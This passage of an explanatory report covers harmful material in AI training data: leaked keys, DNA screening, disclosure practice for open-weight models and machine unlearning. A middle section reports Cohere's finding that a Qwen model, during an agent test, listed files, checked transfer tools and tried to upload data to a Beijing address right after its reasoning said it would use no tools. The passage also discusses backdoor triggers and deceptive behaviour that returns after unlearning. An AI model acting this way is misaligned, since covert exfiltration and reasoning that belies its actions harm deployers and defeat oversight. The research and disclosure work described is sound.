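Figures for longer periods come from companies that sell tools for finding leaked secrets, and so have an interest in alarming results. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) followed secrets that the company had found to be valid in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% a year later. For secrets found in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the shares still valid were 66%, 70% and 77%. GitGuardian thinks owners leave old secrets in place because they fear breaking systems that depend on them.

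Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) also suggests neglect. In August 2026 the company retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. Among the accounts whose spending it could see, the median for the previous month was three cents, so a typical key probably belongs to a forgotten experiment. However, 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account. Warning owners directly may help with keys like these, since those whom Demir and colleagues emailed cancelled 55% of their AWS keys.

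Issuers can revoke a leaked key without waiting for the customer to act, but they risk disrupting the customer's business. When AWS detects a leaked key, it instead blocks some of the most dangerous actions, notifies the customer and leaves the key otherwise working. Truffle Security found 929 restricted keys that could still log in. AWS had flagged at least 112 of them three or more years earlier.

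GitHub goes further and cancels its own access tokens when anyone reports them. In March 2026 it extended this to more kinds of token, and GitHub (2026) invites people to submit tokens they have found "even if they aren't yours". Accepting reports from anyone is reasonable because a person must have a token to report it, which is good evidence that it has leaked. Someone with bad intentions could also usually do more harm by using the token than by getting it cancelled. GitHub tells the owner afterwards, according to its *Revocation* documentation.

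Ferry and colleagues found 2,622 leaked private keys whose web certificates were still valid. They sent more than 4,300 emails to the owners and got 54 answers. They then submitted 2,193 certificates to the authorities that had issued them. By January 2026, the authorities had revoked at least 484 of these, and 1,534 had expired, some perhaps after being revoked. At least 162 were still valid.

A secret that expires becomes harmless even if nobody notices the leak. The industry body that sets the rules for web certificates has voted to cut their maximum life to 47 days by March 2029. Months usually pass between a crawl and the release of a model trained on it, so a secret that lasted only 47 days would normally expire before anyone could extract it from the weights. But many owners renew a certificate without changing its private key, so a leaked key can remain usable after the first certificate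 expires. Ferry and colleagues traced one leaked key to 4,614 certificates over three years.

### What else people can neutralise from outside the model

Like a leaked password, other material can be made harmless without changing the model when its harm depends on something another party controls. An access key, for example, has a single issuer, and nobody can use the key without going through that issuer. The protection is weaker when control is divided among many parties or when people can get around them.

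Suppose a model has memorised code for attacking a flaw in a popular program. The code works only on computers that still have the flaw. The program's maker can issue a patch, but it protects only the computers whose owners install it (see "Who should be told, and when, if no fix reaches every copy?").

A home address is harmful because it is true, and it stops being true only if the person moves. That puts the burden on the victim, and few people will move for this reason. People often keep even their phone numbers, which are much easier to change. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) compared active WhatsApp accounts with the phone numbers from a leak of Facebook users' data that became public in 2021. Of 488 million leaked numbers, 281 million, or 58%, were still active on WhatsApp more than six years after someone had first collected them.

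No one can make an abuse image harmless with a comparable change. Viewing the image itself violates the child, and anyone with a copy can view it without an issuer's permission or a supplier's help.

A dangerous laboratory method cannot be cancelled like a password, but a person who wants to use it may need materials from a company that can refuse to sell them. For example, many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works equally well whether the customer learned the method from a model or a textbook, and it requires no change to any model. It does not help if the method requires only ordinary supplies.

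In the United States, screening was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government published a policy that makes it compulsory for part of the market. According to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

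The policy leaves large gaps. It does not bind researchers without federal funding, who may be the people a government should worry about most. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could extend the system to them. The policy also does not apply abroad, although Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. It exempts benchtop machines already in laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told reporters that someone could also try to avoid detection by splitting an order among suppliers.

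Even the field's targets allow for some failures. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want it to be unclear which suppliers might let an order through, so that someone planning an attack cannot pick the weakest one.

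Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that someone could alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening, but would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would limit the damage from an outbreak whatever its source.

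## Who should be told, and when, if no fix reaches every copy?

An issuer can cancel a leaked key, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order, only after someone has told them about the danger. Software engineers have a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it and publishes only once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. This works fairly well for programs that users update, but badly for open-weight models, because releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have.

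### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a stranger can take over a mail server by sending it a specially written request. She writes privately to the company that makes the software, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The company acknowledges the report and starts work on a fix. Both sides keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready, because a description would also show attackers what to do. Engineers call this an embargo. The company then releases the fix with a public notice, which usually gives the flaw's CVE identifier, its number in an international catalogue, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the 2021 flaw in the logging program Log4j.

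People who find flaws set deadlines because some companies would otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years. The customary 90 days comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If the company releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days to fix it.

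All this assumes that someone is responsible for the product, that they can make a fix, and that users will install it.

An emergency in October 2026 strained the custom. Researchers using AI models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The maintainers released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but word of the flaws had already leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports widespread fear that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before site owners could update. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass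 attacks.

The leak left site owners less time to respond, but they could still install a fix from PHP's maintainers, and nearly all of them wanted it.

### What changes with a downloaded model

It is often unclear who is responsible for an open-weight model. At least four organisations were involved in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example. Casper and colleagues point out that open models commonly go through many rounds of modification, often in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), so a finder can't write to all their makers.

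There may also be no fix. PHP's maintainers could correct the faulty code, but no one can find the specific part of a weights file that holds a medical record or a tendency to write insecure programs. The developer can retrain the model without the material, which is expensive, or try to alter the weights (see "Can the material be removed from the weights?"). If neither is practical, a 90-day deadline loses most of its purpose, which is to speed up a fix. The problem is then worth keeping secret only while someone is using the time to act. For example, an issuer may need a day to cancel a key, and a dataset's maintainers may need a few days to withdraw a file safely.

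Even a good fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. The developer has no list of users to warn because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, developers cannot see who is running their released weights.

Some users will not want the fix. A website's owner is normally a different person from the attacker, and installs a patch to keep the attacker out. But someone who uses their own copy of an image model to make abuse images is both owner and attacker, so they have no interest in a safer version.

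### How much to publish

A public notice is often the only way to warn businesses that have built on a model, or people whose data is in it. It also reaches anyone who might want to misuse the model, and may prompt them to save a copy before the download page disappears. The risk depends on how much the notice reveals.

The most cautious choice is to announce only that a problem exists. Project Zero has done something like this since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the company, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. It does this to alert other companies that build on the product, so they are ready to pass the fix on to their users. A model developer could likewise announce that it had found harmful material in the training data and would say more by a certain date. Businesses could then put off new uses of the model, and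 attackers would learn little.

But a warning without details is much less useful when no fix is coming. A hospital that runs the model would not know whether to check its outputs for patients' names, disconnect it from the internet or stop using it. The people whose records are in the data would not know that the announcement concerned them. The details might not stay secret for long anyway, since anyone with the weights can search them without limit.

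Naming the kind of material helps deployers respond. If the developer says that the data contained personal records, deployers can filter outputs. If it says that someone planted text to corrupt the code the model writes, they can review the code they already have from it. How much the disclosure helps misusers depends on the material. People making explicit images already preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the news about its training data probably told them little of practical use. An announcement that a model had trained on a rare method for growing a named pathogen could help a misuser far more. In that case, the developer can describe the material broadly, for instance as "restricted biological information", without naming the organism.

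Publishing the material's location (the web address, the dataset entry or the exact text) lets other researchers check the claim and lets people clean their own copies of a dataset. It can also do immediate damage, which is why LAION disguised its deletions. The location of a working key is safe to publish only after the issuer has cancelled the key.

The hardest case is a phrase that triggers planted behaviour. Publishing the phrase lets deployers block it in users' requests, but it also lets anyone try it on systems whose owners missed the notice, and the phrase can't be revoked. A short private warning to the largest deployers, followed by publication, seems the least bad course. Keeping the phrase secret permanently would protect people from attackers who don't already know it, but not from whoever planted it.

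### Who should get the private report

The developer should be told, mainly because it may be the only party able to check whether the material was used in training. Outsiders often lack the information to check. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, for example, gives Alibaba a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, although the company has published a general description of the 36 trillion tokens used to train its Qwen 3 models. The developer also has the most to lose from publicity, so whoever finds the material needs to give it a deadline and have someone else to turn to.

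The hosting site can remove the model or put a warning on its page. The warning may be more useful to existing users, who might come back to the page for help or a newer version. A dataset's maintainers can stop the next developer from downloading the same material, though they can't repair any model.

Anyone who finds suspected abuse images should first report them to a hotline, sending links rather than files, because saving or forwarding the pictures may be a crime. Thiel's team reported to the child-protection centres. LAION complained that the team should have told it first, and the complaint has some merit, because a few days' private notice would have let LAION withdraw its list before the press knew what was in it. But the outsider who prompted the Stanford search had already reported the entries without result, which is a reason not to rely on one recipient. Telling the hotlines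 first and LAION soon afterwards would have met both concerns.

Regulators are slower, but they can make demands that a finder cannot (see "What can courts and regulators order?"). They are most useful when a developer does not answer.

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, as the PHP maintainers learned. This is another reason to keep the secret period short when several organisations have to know. The table gives a reasonable allocation for each kind of material.

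| Material | Who should hear first | What to publish early | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working credentials | The issuer, then the owner | The model and the types of key | Each key, until the issuer has cancelled it |
| Personal data | The developer and the dataset's maintainers | The kind of record, and how people can ask whether theirs is included | Names and dataset entries |
| Abuse images | A hotline | The dataset and the models trained on it | Links, permanently |
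| Dangerous instructions | The developer and government specialists | The broad subject | The document and the particular method |
| Planted behaviour | The developer and the largest deployers | What the model does and how to limit the damage | The trigger, for a short time |

### Cohere's report on a Qwen model

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere published a warning about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that its competitor Alibaba had released as open weights in August. Cohere had been testing the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a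 short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The model had just concluded in its written reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. A service handling ten million agent actions a week might still see up to 100 such attempts. Cohere also reported much higher figures, including 23% to 36% of completions in which the model tried to contact the address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. But Cohere got those results by writing the beginning of the model's command, so they do not show how often the model does this in ordinary use.

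The cause is unknown. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports two possible causes suggested by Cohere, a deliberate design or a leftover from training, such as data that Alibaba had failed to remove from its training environments. If it was a leftover, the case belongs with the others here, because training material changed the model's behaviour unintentionally. Le Recul reports that a separate investigation by the testing company Vals AI found no evidence that Qwen models were maliciously sending data to China, but did find related behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that can run on much less powerful computers.

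It is unclear whether Cohere told Alibaba first. The Reuters story mentions no private warning, only that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours. Alibaba had still made no statement by the next day, when Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that it had not answered questions from two other news outlets either. By then people had downloaded the model more than three million times.

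Cohere had a commercial reason to publish. It sells its own models to businesses and governments that want control over their data, and *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* opens by attacking the idea that running a downloaded model on one's own servers keeps data safe. Cohere also gave critics what they needed to check its work, including the raw record of the run and a script for repeating the test. One of its founders told The Register that the company had no evidence of intent. A co-founder's public warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" was accurate, but many readers will have taken it to mean more than the test showed.

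There is a good argument for publishing at once in a case like this. Deployers could protect themselves the same day by blocking outgoing connections, without a new model from Alibaba. Ninety days of silence would have left them exposed, and the fix could not have reached their copies anyway.

The argument is weaker for the exact storage address, which was in the published record. Le Recul reports that no storage space existed at that address and that someone else could have claimed it. That person might then have received whatever any copy of the model sent there. Alibaba runs the storage service, so it could presumably have reserved the name, which would have protected every copy from that danger without changing the weights. A day or two of private notice would have been enough. The model also produced other addresses in Cohere's tests, so reserving this one would have solved only part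 of the problem.

### Reporting schemes and identifiers for AI flaws

Cohere was free to choose its own procedure because no accepted one exists for flaws in AI models. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose the main parts of one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can quickly reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. They also want developers to accept reports about more than security and to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Because a flaw in one company's model often turns up in others, they call for a body that would pass each report to everyone affected.

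A coordinating body would be particularly useful for open weights, because it could reach hosting sites and makers of popular derivatives that a lone researcher would miss. The promise not to sue is less useful here. It protects someone who breaks a company's terms while testing its hosted service, but no company can exempt a researcher from the criminal law on abuse images.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), adds an independent panel to settle disputes about whether something is a flaw. Such disputes are likely, since a developer might well argue that a model's knowledge of virology is a feature. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, China's standards committee TC260 has recommended that model developers and open-source communities work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks.

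The CVE catalogue already covers some of these cases. Its rules define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, which does not exclude model weights. One 2019 entry, CVE-2019-20634, describes how outsiders could copy the machine-learning model in an email filter by collecting its scores. A model that outputs working keys could probably qualify too, and so could one secretly trained to write insecure code. Abuse images in the training data would not obviously qualify, because they harm the children in them rather than the security of a computer.

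An identifier would also miss many affected copies. Companies find vulnerable software by comparing the names and versions of their programs with the catalogue. A derivative has its own name and often no reliable record of the model it came from, so the comparison would find nothing. The scheme would work better if hosting sites recorded each model's ancestry and passed warnings down from parent to derivative.

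### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must send a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which for a freely downloaded model would probably mean a public notice. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may inform users itself.

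The Act does not clearly cover a weights file released on its own. It applies to hardware and software, and defines software as computer code, which does not neatly describe a list of learned numbers. The Act much more clearly covers a company that sells an app or a device with a model inside. That company would have to report an exploited flaw even if the flaw came from someone else's weights. From December 2027, it must also tell whoever makes or maintains the faulty component.

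A developer that releases its product for free may still fall under the Act. This depends on whether it supplies the product as part of a commercial activity, which can include giving software away to attract customers to a paid service. Non-profit organisations that support open-source software have lighter duties, and unpaid volunteers generally have none.

Most discoveries of harmful training data would not trigger the duty to report an exploited vulnerability, whoever shipped the model. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Finding a medical record or an abuse image in a dataset is not evidence of that. People who make illegal pictures with a model on their own computers don't meet the condition either, because they own the systems. Cohere's test would not have met it, because the upload failed and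 no attacker was involved. If somebody had claimed the Beijing address and collected a company's files from it, the maker of the product that sent the files might have had 24 hours to report it.

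## Can the material be removed from the weights?

When a developer finds harmful material after releasing a model, the surest way to correct the model is to train it again without the material, but that can cost about as much as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They call the data they want to remove the forget set. Most of these methods seem to hide the material rather than remove it, and a little further training often brings it back.

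### Retraining without the material

To retrain a model, the developer deletes the forget set from the dataset and repeats the whole training run from random weights. The deleted items cannot have affected the new weights, because the new run never used them. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" for unlearning, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Retraining is expensive because the developer also discards everything the model learned from harmless data.

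The developer also has to find every copy, because deleting one page with a patient's record achieves little if five other pages repeat it. Sometimes it isn't clear what to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request to delete pictures of them should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background.

Researchers can still compare unlearning methods that need less computation with retraining. Comparing individual weights isn't useful because training involves randomness, such as shuffling the data, so two runs on the same dataset produce different weights. Researchers instead compare the range of models that unlearning might produce with the range that retraining might produce.

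Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the two distributions to be identical, so that any given model is exactly as likely to come from one procedure as from the other. A common looser definition allows a small difference, using the same mathematics as differentially private training. Write *D* for the training data, *F* for the forget set, *A* for the training procedure and *U* for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning meets the definition if, for every set *S* of possible models,

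P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The probability on the left is the chance of getting a model in *S* by training on everything and then unlearning. The one on the right is the chance of getting such a model by retraining. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between them, and delta (δ) allows for rare exceptions. If both are zero, the two distributions must be identical.

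For example, let *S* be all the models that print a certain patient's diagnosis when asked for it. Suppose one retrained model in 1,000 would do so by a lucky guess. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about 1.1 unlearned models in 1,000 can do so.

This guarantee is about the procedure, and nobody can confirm it by examining the finished weights, since different datasets can in principle lead to the same weights. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all the methods with proofs of this kind are for models that sort things into categories, and they don't carry over directly to models that generate text or images. For those, researchers usually have to settle for testing the model's outputs.

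### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a way to retrain with less computation. The developer splits the data at random into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. Each item is in only one shard, so to delete it the developer retrains one model on a twentieth of the data. The developer can save more time by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time, and saving a copy of the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the copy saved just before the slice containing the deleted item was added.

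The saving shrinks as deletions accumulate. Any one deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, and ten scattered deletions all miss it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8.0,

or 40% of the total. A thousand deletions would almost certainly touch all 20. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three requests per shard, which here means 60. Copies count as well. The WalkScore key that Leon found 57,029 times in Common Crawl would be in every shard unless the developer had removed duplicates first.

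Sharding also makes the combined model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. On a simple dataset of shopping records, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder test of recognising objects in photos, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and lost more than 19 points. They could reduce this loss by starting every part from a model already trained on other data, but then the method can't delete anything the shared starting model learned.

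*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exact guarantee holds only if people's deletion requests do not depend on the models already published. That is a poor assumption for leaked data, since people may well request deletion after seeing a model print something about them. The paper offers a modified version of SISA that allows for such requests.

Sharding cannot repair an ordinary model after its release, because the developer has to choose it before training. Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that nobody can convert afterwards. A developer could use shards for the next model, but the ImageNet result suggests that 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the web, would be a poor substitute for one trained on all of it.

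### Raising the loss on the forget set

Other methods start from the finished weights and adjust them. The simplest is gradient ascent, which amounts to running training in reverse. A language model's loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Ordinary training lowers this loss. In gradient ascent, the developer raises it on the forget set, usually while continuing to lower it on other text, known as the retain set. The quantity to minimise is

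loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set,

where λ sets how hard to push.

Because −log *p* has no upper limit, the procedure can still improve its score by pushing the probability of the forgotten words from one in a million to one in a billion, and it may damage other abilities in the process. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that earlier researchers have documented this damage. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler alternative that pushes less as the text's probability falls further below what it was under the original model.

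Researchers usually judge these methods by giving the model the beginning of a passage it was meant to forget, or a question about it, and measuring how closely the output matches the original text or answer. They also run ordinary tests to see whether the model has lost anything else. But a model that no longer repeats a passage when asked may still have it in the weights.

### Disrupting a whole subject

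Gradient ascent is a natural choice for removing a particular document. But a developer worried about biological weapons wants to remove a subject, and may not know which documents the model learned it from. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presents a method for removing a subject and a test of whether the removal has worked.

When a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use to produce the answer. The method, now known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), retrains a few layers so that dangerous texts produce meaningless activations and ordinary texts produce the same ones as before. It minimises

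‖*h*(forget text) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖².

Here *h* is the activations of the changed model at one chosen layer, *h*₀ those of the original model, and *u* a random direction. The number *c* sets how large the meaningless activations should be, and α sets the weight given to leaving other subjects alone. An early version, CUT, pushed the activations in the direction that separates a prompt telling the model it is a novice at a subject from one telling it that it is an expert, instead of in a random direction.

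The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but Li and colleagues removed anything they considered sensitive. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. By this measure, unlearning succeeds if the score falls to about 25% while scores on general tests stay the same.

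CUT reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by only 1.5 points, mostly in subjects close to the targeted ones, such as introductory virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that this happens because RMU disturbs the activations indiscriminately, although different kinds of knowledge overlap there.

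Li and colleagues also tried to bypass the unlearning with an automatic search for prompts. The search made the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, answer a dangerous question in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

These are good results for a hosted model. Li and colleagues describe a provider that applies unlearning before serving the model to the public, so an attacker can only send requests. The results don't show what happens when the attacker has the weights. The test is also easier to pass by guessing than it looks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that writes gibberish about viruses will score about 25% whether or not it has kept the facts.

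### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. If someone trains a model on the forgotten documents themselves, relearning doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the weights, because a model will learn those documents even if it was never trained on them before. To find out whether unlearning removed anything, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the documents, or train the unlearned model on text that doesn't contain the answers.

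*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning methods with retraining from scratch, using a Llama 2 model and questions about invented authors. Models that had unlearned the answers by gradient ascent or NPO recovered them rapidly when trained on them again. Models that had unlearned them by the paper's own method took longer, but still relearned the answers faster than a model retrained from scratch.

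The second kind of experiment gives stronger evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless text can bring back forgotten content that it does not contain, and attributes much of this effect to similar sentence structure in the harmless text and the forgotten content.

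Removed behaviour can return just as fast. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes removing a model's habit of giving deceptive answers and then retraining the model on examples of that habit. The model gave deceptive answers to only 2% or 3% of test questions after ten examples, but to 88% after 25. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove planted behaviour from a released model, although an attacker would need to know what the behaviour was. More generally, Bengio, Clare and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that people can reverse current unlearning techniques with fewer than 100 examples.

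Researchers have begun to work out why further training can restore unlearned material. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning. They were almost the same for the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end, where the model turns what it has worked out into words. The model seems to have mostly learned to say something else. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the usual methods mainly change the largest patterns in the activations, which further training easily restores. The paper proposes changing smaller patterns too, and finds that those changes mostly survive further training meant to undo them.

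*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports further progress with a different way of updating the weights. Its models unlearned a tenth of a dataset, then were trained again on a random tenth of that portion. With the new updates, the models treated with NPO stayed close throughout retraining to a model that had never seen the forgotten data. Those treated with RMU also improved, but still recovered more. This is better evidence than a low test score because it compares the models with one that never saw the data. However, it covers one fairly small attack, and someone with a copy of the weights can try others for as long as they like.

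Relearning matters even without an attacker, because companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents. If harmless training can undo unlearning, a company that downloads a corrected model may accidentally bring the problem back, and probably won't test for it.

### Whether unlearning aims at the right thing

Bogen and colleagues object that people use the word "unlearning" for two different aims, a problem that better methods would not solve. One aim is removal, which means that certain data had no influence on the weights. The other is suppression, which means that the model does not output certain things. A developer can achieve either without the other.

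The relearning experiments show that a model can retain material after its output has been suppressed. Removing material can also fail to stop a model from producing it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs of him at places like Disney World. Similarly, a model retrained without one patient's record might infer the patient's illness from similar patients' records and a few facts in the prompt. This is why Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks. They think unlearning may be of limited use, but doubt that it will ever fully satisfy the law (see "What can courts and regulators order?").

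I find it hard to see a reply that works for every kind of material, but there are good replies for some of them.

For a random access key, removal and suppression have much the same effect, because a model that never saw the key can't work it out from other keys. For dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues proposed combining unlearning with controlled access and the screening of DNA orders. A company that hosts a model and doesn't want it to explain anthrax to users may need only suppression, since it can watch for attempts to get round the suppression. That argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, because its developer can't monitor how people use it.

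O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so that removing the right documents prevents a model from learning it. General tendencies, such as using offensive language, probably don't depend on so few documents.

Abuse images should be removed from the weights regardless of how this affects the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues say that removal may be necessary for illegal material of this kind, though not sufficient. Thorn objected that abuse images had helped form the weights Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses to make every picture. Retraining without the images would address that objection in a way that teaching the existing model not to draw certain things would not.

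### Leaving the material out before training

If knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer may do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and filtering the data for some of them. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

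The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does.

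The filtering did not help when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not gain much from having a model read it. That is somewhat reassuring for now, though a more capable model could presumably do more with the same paper.

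Measured in money, 300 million tokens is very little protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues reply, in effect, that getting good training material is harder for an attacker than getting the computing. WMDP, which is deliberately harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make.

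Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses, and then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. Restoring the lost ability took only about $80 of computing, even for the largest model, which had three billion weights. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard the removed material is to find elsewhere. It may be weak for material discovered in a web crawl, which was on the public web when the crawler found it.

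*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that even when a model contains no information from the documents filtered out of its training data, this does not limit how easily it can learn them later. In one experiment, a filtered model learned more slowly than an unfiltered one, reaching 58.5% accuracy on its training questions when the unfiltered model had reached 68.9%. After an adjustment that did not change any of its outputs, the filtered model reached 69.3%.

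Glarou and Jaggi tried to make a filtered subject harder for a model to learn later. They trained small models with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and, every 50 training steps, took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for their largest model, with about a billion weights, were as follows.

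| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The third method comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which notes that unwanted words often appear in otherwise useful documents. The fourth is clearly the best here, and its advantage grew with model size. RMU added little to filtering at any size. Still, two million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's training text. The numbers are not comparable with the 300 million of O'Brien and colleagues, who measured correct answers to questions rather than how well a model predicts medical papers. A model may get better at that prediction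 partly by picking up the papers' style.

### Children's pictures and hacking

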